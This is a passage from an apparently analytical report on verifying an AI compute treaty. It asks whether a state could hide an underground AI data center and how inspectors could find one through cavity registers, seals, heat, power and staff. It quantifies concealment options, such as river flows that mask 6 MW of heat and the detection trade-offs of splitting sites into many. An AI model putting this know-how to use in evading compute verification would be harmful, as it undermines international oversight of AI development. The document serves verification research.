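An agreement could require each state to declare its large underground cavities, including empty ones. A register would list each cavity's location, entrances, volume, owner, use and power supply. Nuclear inspections offer a partial precedent, since the IAEA's Additional Protocol requires states to declare the location and operating status of their uranium mines.

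Choosing the minimum size is difficult. A threshold of 63,000 m³ would miss a purpose-built AI site. At 16,000 m³, the register would include every ordinary two-lane road tunnel longer than about 230 m, along with metro stations, storage caverns and many mines. It would be more practical to register them all but visit only those that pass a screening like the one above. At one week per site, a single team could visit the 85 American candidates in about 20 months.

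On a baseline visit, inspectors would map the cavity with a laser scanner, photograph the electrical equipment, and record vibration and gravity at the surface. On later visits, they would look for changes. Cavity surveys would then be useful again, because a new hall dug from inside a registered mine would not be in the baseline. But a 16,000 m³ hall would lower surface gravity by only 29 microgals at a depth of 100 m and 3 microgals at 300 m, so a small, deep extension could still go undetected.

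Seals suit closed mines because nobody has an everyday reason to enter. Inspectors could put a tamper-evident seal on each entrance and add a camera or geophone that sends an alert if equipment starts running. Landowners and safety officials would sometimes need to go in, but those visits should be rare enough to arrange in advance.

A working mine needs a different method, such as monitoring what passes through its gate. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors did this at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk from 1988 to 2001, checking vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. AI servers are much easier to get past a gate. The reference site's 4,600 H100s would fit in about 575 servers weighing roughly 75 tonnes in total, a few truckloads that the concealer could spread over as many months as they chose. Newer hardware might need only two or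 three truckloads. Inspectors would have a better chance of spotting transformers, large pumps and cooling equipment, but mines also have innocent uses for those.

Short-notice visits are therefore essential at working mines. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA usually gives 24 hours' notice, but in some cases as little as two hours. Someone hiding a data center might remove 20 racks in a day, but would struggle to remove the pipes, switchgear and cable trays that served them. Inspectors would also need the right to choose which tunnels to enter, since a mine operator could otherwise steer them away from the part that holds the data center.

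### Workings that nobody declares

Even an honest government could not provide a complete register. Britain has required coal operators to deposit plans of abandoned mines only since 1872, centuries after coal mining began there. Plans can also be wrong. In July 2002, miners at Quecreek in Pennsylvania broke into a flooded abandoned mine that their map placed about 90 m away. If a mining company can be wrong about the workings next to its own, an inspector should expect many errors in a national register.

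Unrecorded workings tend to be old, though, which limits their value to a concealer. Many are narrow, flooded or collapsed, and repairing them would create the truck traffic and spoil that reuse was supposed to avoid. Newer workings with large rooms are more likely to appear in company records, tax files or old aerial photographs. An inspector could check the register against these sources and ask about any workings missing from it. An omission would not prove cheating, but the state would have to explain it or allow a visit.

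Secret military sites are a more serious gap. Happer and colleagues wrote in 1999 that states had built hundreds of underground installations and were building many more. These sites are often dry, strong and already supplied with power, and guards can keep people away without attracting much notice. A government might refuse to list a bunker because it really is a command post, and outsiders couldn't distinguish that from a refusal meant to hide AI servers.

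Inspectors could accept limited access instead. The host might cover sensitive equipment and let them see only enough to rule out a large server hall. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows hosts to shroud equipment and restrict inspectors' routes during challenge inspections. Limited access works better for detecting a data center than a few barrels of chemicals, because 6 MW of computing needs thick cables and large pipes that are hard to conceal. But no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention, so even if a treaty allowed such visits, they might never happen at the military sites where they mattered most.

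## Heat, power and people that rock does not hide

Heat would escape from an underground data center even if the government kept inspectors out. A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so the reference site would produce 6 MW of heat day and night. It would also need staff and a constant supply of electricity.

### How much heat the rock can take

A concealer might hope that the surrounding rock would soak up the heat. If the walls stay a fixed amount warmer than the undisturbed rock, the heat flowing into each square meter is:

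q = kΔT / √(παt)

Here k is the rock's thermal conductivity, about 3 W per meter per degree for granite, and ΔT is how far the wall is above the rock's original temperature. The thermal diffusivity α, about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s, sets how fast heat spreads, and t is the time since heating began. The heat flow keeps falling because the rock near the wall warms up. After a year with walls 20 °C above the original temperature, the flow is about 5 W/m², so absorbing 6 MW would take about 1.1 million m² of wall.

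A 750 m tunnel with the reference site's volume has about 28,500 m² of floor, walls and roof. After a year, the surrounding rock would be absorbing about 150 kW, or 2.5% of the site's heat. If the heat had no other outlet, the tunnel walls would warm by 20 °C in about 14 hours.

The formula treats the wall as flat. Around a tunnel, heat spreads outward in all directions, so the rock can absorb more than the formula gives. For this tunnel, the correction almost doubles the estimate after a year, but the rock still absorbs less than 5% of the load.

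Long, narrow mine workings absorb heat better. The 9 km of tunnel at Zhujiahe, the closed Chinese coal mine, would have about 120,000 m² of wall. In granite, tunnels of that size could absorb roughly 1.8 MW after one year and 1.2 MW after ten, but only if the operator kept warm air moving through all of them. If the mine were flooded, 6 MW of heat would warm the water by 20 °C in less than three weeks.

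Heat takes many decades to travel 100 m through granite, so the ground above the hall would look normal in a thermal image. An inspector has to look for where the operator releases the heat.

### Air shafts and cooling equipment

Epoch AI estimates an ordinary data center's power capacity by counting the cooling units and fans in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. About 43% of US commercial buildings larger than 18,500 m² have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. However, 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in about 2,000 m². A row of cooling towers is therefore suspicious beside a building that small, and would be even more so beside a mine entrance.

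At 6 MW, the reference site could use smaller air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels. These are unremarkable in a town, but a closed mine does not need them.

A site that vents its heat up a shaft, in air warmed by about 15 °C, has less equipment on the surface. Thermal cameras barely register warm air, but they can detect the surfaces it heats, such as the shaft's rim and any grilles.

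The opening of a shaft 6 m across covers 28 m². The Landsat-8 satellite's thermal images have a resolution of 100 m, so an opening 15 °C warmer than its surroundings would raise the average temperature of one pixel by about 0.04 °C, which is too little to notice. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite with a resolution of 3.5 m, could show the same opening as about two warm pixels. But air from any deep mine is warmer than its surroundings on a winter night, so a warm shaft is good evidence only at a mine that is supposed to be closed.

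Happer and colleagues suggested looking for the shimmer that warm air from a vent causes in the scenery behind it. In their example, an observer 3 km from the vent uses a lens 6 cm across, and the background is a hillside 7 km behind the vent. They calculated that the hillside would appear to move about 70 times as far as the smallest movement the lens can resolve. However, their value for how strongly air bends light is more than three times too high. A more realistic figure is about 20 times, or 10 times if the air is 15 °C warmer than its surroundings instead of the 30 °C they assumed. The shimmer should still be easy to see on a calm day, but only from near ground level, because from above the background is only a few meters behind the warm air and appears to move very little.

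### Rivers, mine water and heating networks

Water can carry the same heat in a much smaller flow. If the water warms by 10 °C, removing 6 MW takes about 140 liters a second, and removing the 130 MW drawn by 100,000 H100s takes about 3 m³ a second. The table shows how much the discharge would warm a river once fully mixed.

| River flow | Warming from 6 MW | Warming from 130 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m³/s | 1.4 °C | 31 °C |
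| 10 m³/s | 0.14 °C | 3.1 °C |
| 100 m³/s | 0.014 °C | 0.31 °C |
| 1,000 m³/s | 0.001 °C | 0.03 °C |

Satellites can detect the warming only if it stands out from natural variation, which Teague and colleagues put at 0.3 to 0.5 °C for the steadier ocean basins. If the lower figure also applied to rivers, any river flowing at more than about 5 m³/s would hide 6 MW of heat once it was fully mixed, and hiding 130 MW would take a flow of about 100 m³/s.

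Thermometers in the water are much more sensitive because an inspector can compare readings from upstream and downstream of a suspected outlet. Carefully matched instruments can agree to within about 0.02 °C, which is in principle enough to detect 6 MW in a river flowing at 70 m³/s. But in sunlight of 500 W/m², a kilometer of river 30 m wide absorbs 15 MW, more than twice the reference site's heat, so the comparison works best at night, with the instruments close together.

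Still water is a poor place to hide heat. A warm layer floating on a lake loses roughly 30 W/m² to the air for each degree of warming, so to shed 6 MW it would have to be 1 °C warmer than normal over about 20 hectares, or 20 Landsat pixels.

A mine that already pumps out water has an outlet for a data center's heat, but the water's natural temperature is easy to predict. Water from 100 m down should emerge at about 13 °C all year. If the data center warmed it to 23 °C, it would be as warm as water from a mine nearly 500 m deep. If the mine pumped only 50 liters a second, the data center's heat would make the discharge almost 29 °C warmer than normal.

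District heating is the best way to keep thermal cameras from revealing the heat, since warm buildings are expected in winter. Over a year, 6 MW would heat about 3,500 homes that each use 15,000 kWh. But demand falls in summer, so the site would need a second outlet. The network's operator would also know how much heat was arriving and from where.

### What a study of underwater data centers implies for rock

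Teague and colleagues analyzed whether anyone could detect a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They assumed it would draw 150 to 200 MW and sit about 35 m down, the depth of current commercial pods.

They concluded that thermal satellites would miss the heat in most open coastal waters. In their calculation, 200 MW of heat would warm a current 100 m wide and 10 m deep by 0.3 °C if it moved at 0.17 m/s. Coastal currents are usually faster, so they would warm less. In calm water, 150 MW would warm a 300 m wide area by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when the warm water stays in the top 10 m. They note that satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km, but that plant generates about 5,900 MW and discharges at the surface.

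The heat results for the seabed cluster apply fairly well to an underground site that discharges into the sea, as Lefdal does. If the water mixes over the same width and depth, a current of only 0.005 m/s keeps the warming from 6 MW below 0.3 °C. The main difference is that an underground site would probably have one outfall, while the seabed cluster would spread its heat over 75 to 100 pods. Water from a single outfall stays warm until it mixes, so it may create a small hot spot.

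Teague and colleagues doubt that HotSat-2 would help, because its infrared band is unsuitable for measuring absolute sea temperature. That objection is weaker for an inspector looking for one warm outfall, who only has to compare neighboring pixels.

The study's results for underwater sound don't apply to rock. It estimates that a hydrophone could pick up the cluster's transformers from 5 to 20 km away, though its estimate of their loudness could be wrong by 15 decibels either way. Water absorbs almost none of a 100 Hz tone, and in shallow water the surface and seabed confine the sound. By the study's formula, the sound pressure falls about a thousandfold between 1 m and 10 km from the source. In granite with a Q of 200, spreading and absorption would weaken the same tone about 230,000-fold over the same distance. An underground site is therefore much harder to hear from several kilometers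 away. However, listening at sea would usually require placing sensors in the other country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from its coast.

Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites less likely than underground ones, mainly because they are harder to build and repair. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables an underwater site needs. Ordinary mining contractors can build an underground site, and technicians can walk in to replace a failed part. They add that data centers on land may be easier to detect once built. This claim seems reasonable, but it is a judgment, because they made no calculations for rock.

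### Power supply as evidence

Scher and Thiergart think a load of 6 MW, about what 5,500 American homes use, is too small to reveal a hidden data center on the electricity grid. The load is unusually steady, which helps an inspector, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's records, and the concealer may control the company.

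The power line gives off a stronger magnetic signal than the machines. A long wire's magnetic field weakens in proportion to distance, while a machine's weakens with the cube of distance. If one amp flows out along a line and returns through the ground, the field 1 km away is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ tesla, about two million times stronger than the field of the small one-amp loop that Happer and colleagues used to represent machinery. Developers had told them about airborne sensors that could detect power lines up to 40 km away and 100 m underground.

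In an industrial country, finding a power line proves little. Happer and colleagues wanted to use these surveys to find the substation that fed a suspected site, then attach a small sensor to the line. The current would show when the site was active, and distortions in its waveform could indicate what kinds of equipment were running. A large AI training run might be recognizable because thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, making the power draw rise and fall within seconds. But batteries can smooth these swings, and someone would have to reach the line to install the sensor.

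Generating power on-site avoids the grid, but it usually produces more heat. To supply 6 MW, diesel engines that are 40% efficient would burn about 36,000 liters a day, roughly one large tanker truckload. The site, including the engines, would give off 15 MW of heat.

Scher and Thiergart suggest naval reactors as a covert power source. The United States has at least 100 of them, with electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts. A reactor turns only about a quarter to a third of its heat into electricity, so a site using 6 MW of electricity would release 18 to 24 MW of heat in all. Hydropower is the main alternative that adds very little heat.

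### Staff, contractors and purchases

Defectors did more than instruments to find North Korea's border tunnels. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. Three of their six proposed layers of verification rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In their whistleblower program, employees could confidentially read some of their employer's declarations and regularly meet inspectors in person. Rewards and anonymous reporting would make it easier to come forward.

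By one count, OpenAI's GPT-4 had 287 named contributors, Meta's Llama 3 had 529 and Google DeepMind's Gemini had 1,254. These totals probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centers. A secret project would try to use fewer people, but it would still need diggers, electricians, drivers and technicians, some of whom might guess what they were working on.

The more people who know the secret, the more likely it is to leak. If each person has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so within five years is about 22% with 50 people and about 78% with 300. The 0.1% is an assumption, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state could pick a small, loyal group and keep it under surveillance. They also expect AI systems to take over some of the technical work, which would leave fewer people who could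 talk.

Repairs make it hard to run the site with almost no staff. Teague and colleagues report that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate, the reference site's 4,600 H100s would have about two a day. Many of these wouldn't need a technician, but failed chips, cables and optical parts would, and replacements would have to be delivered.

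Purchases leave records that are separate from what the staff know. Baker and colleagues suggest checking suppliers' documents, auditing company accounts and tracing chips from the factory to their destruction. They treat documents and audits as supplements because a state can forge papers, though forgery is riskier when employees can report it.

Outsiders can use records to trace most AI chips to an owner, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities holding only 15% of them. Epoch AI's search covered only large sites, so a more thorough one would find more.

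Transformers are useful evidence mainly for big sites. Factories and shopping centers also buy transformers suitable for 6 MW, so one more order would not stand out. A transformer for 130 MW is usually built to order by one of a limited number of manufacturers, and the buyer may wait two years or more. Investigators therefore have far fewer customers to check.

### How the concealment measures affect this evidence

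A deeper site uses more power and gives off more heat. At 1,000 m, ventilation, drainage and chillers could add more than 1 MW to the reference site's 6 MW. A deep site also has few routes to the surface, so its heat comes out in one or two places.

Some steps that make a site quieter also make its heat easier to detect. Liquid cooling removes fans and chillers, but the coolant runs hotter, and so do the outdoor coolers that release the heat. A thermal camera can pick out a 45 °C cooler much more easily than a shaft releasing air at 30 °C.

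Industry helps the concealer most with heat and power, because a large smelter's own power use and heat would hide an extra 6 MW. Hiding the data center from the smelter's managers and workers is harder. Reusing a closed mine reduces the number of construction workers, but a power line or warm stream is harder to explain there than at a smelter.

Splitting the computing among small sites reduces the heat and power at each one. If 20 sites shared a 130 MW load, each would need about 150 liters of cooling water a second, instead of 3,000 liters for a single site. But the concealer would then have 20 power supplies and at least 20 entrances to guard, plus network links between the sites. If each site had 50 people, the total would be 1,000, and at the 0.1% rate there would be a 63% chance of a leak in the first year.

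The same problem applies to detection by instruments. Suppose a single large site has a 20% chance of discovery. Splitting it into 20 sites lowers the chance that at least one is found only if each site's chance is below about 1.1%, assuming that the chances are independent. Finding one small site would remove only a twentieth of the hidden computing, but it would prove that the state had broken the agreement.

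### How much computing a state could hide

Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. They add that a government determined to cheat could afford to split its chips this way even if it raised the cost of training by 30%.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about catching such a state. They argue that whistleblowers and chip records could reveal small clusters as well as large ones. They also expect an underground data center to cost more and involve more accomplices than one that does not need to be hidden from satellites.

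Koopmanschap and Barten take a position between these two. They can't rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they consider one of that size difficult to hide. They say that active concealment needs more research and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities.

Much of this disagreement is about size. A single site with 100,000 H100s would need about 12,500 servers and a 130 MW power supply. Cooling it would take about 7,000 m³ of air a second, or water from a large river or the sea. A state probably could not build all that without leaving several kinds of evidence. Heat and power are much less of an obstacle at 6 MW. A patient state could plausibly run the reference site beside a medium-sized river, especially if it had dug the hall and bought the chips before the agreement began.

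Whether it could run 20 such sites depends mainly on people, and the public evidence on this is poor. The known cases of secret underground construction are those that somebody discovered, so they can't show how often secrecy succeeds.

A small hidden site could become more dangerous over time as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given AI capability about threefold each year. At that rate, after two years 4,600 H100s could do what took about 41,000 at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that restrictions on research might slow this trend. They would have to slow it considerably, because otherwise the same 4,600 chips would pass the equivalent of 100,000 in less than three years.
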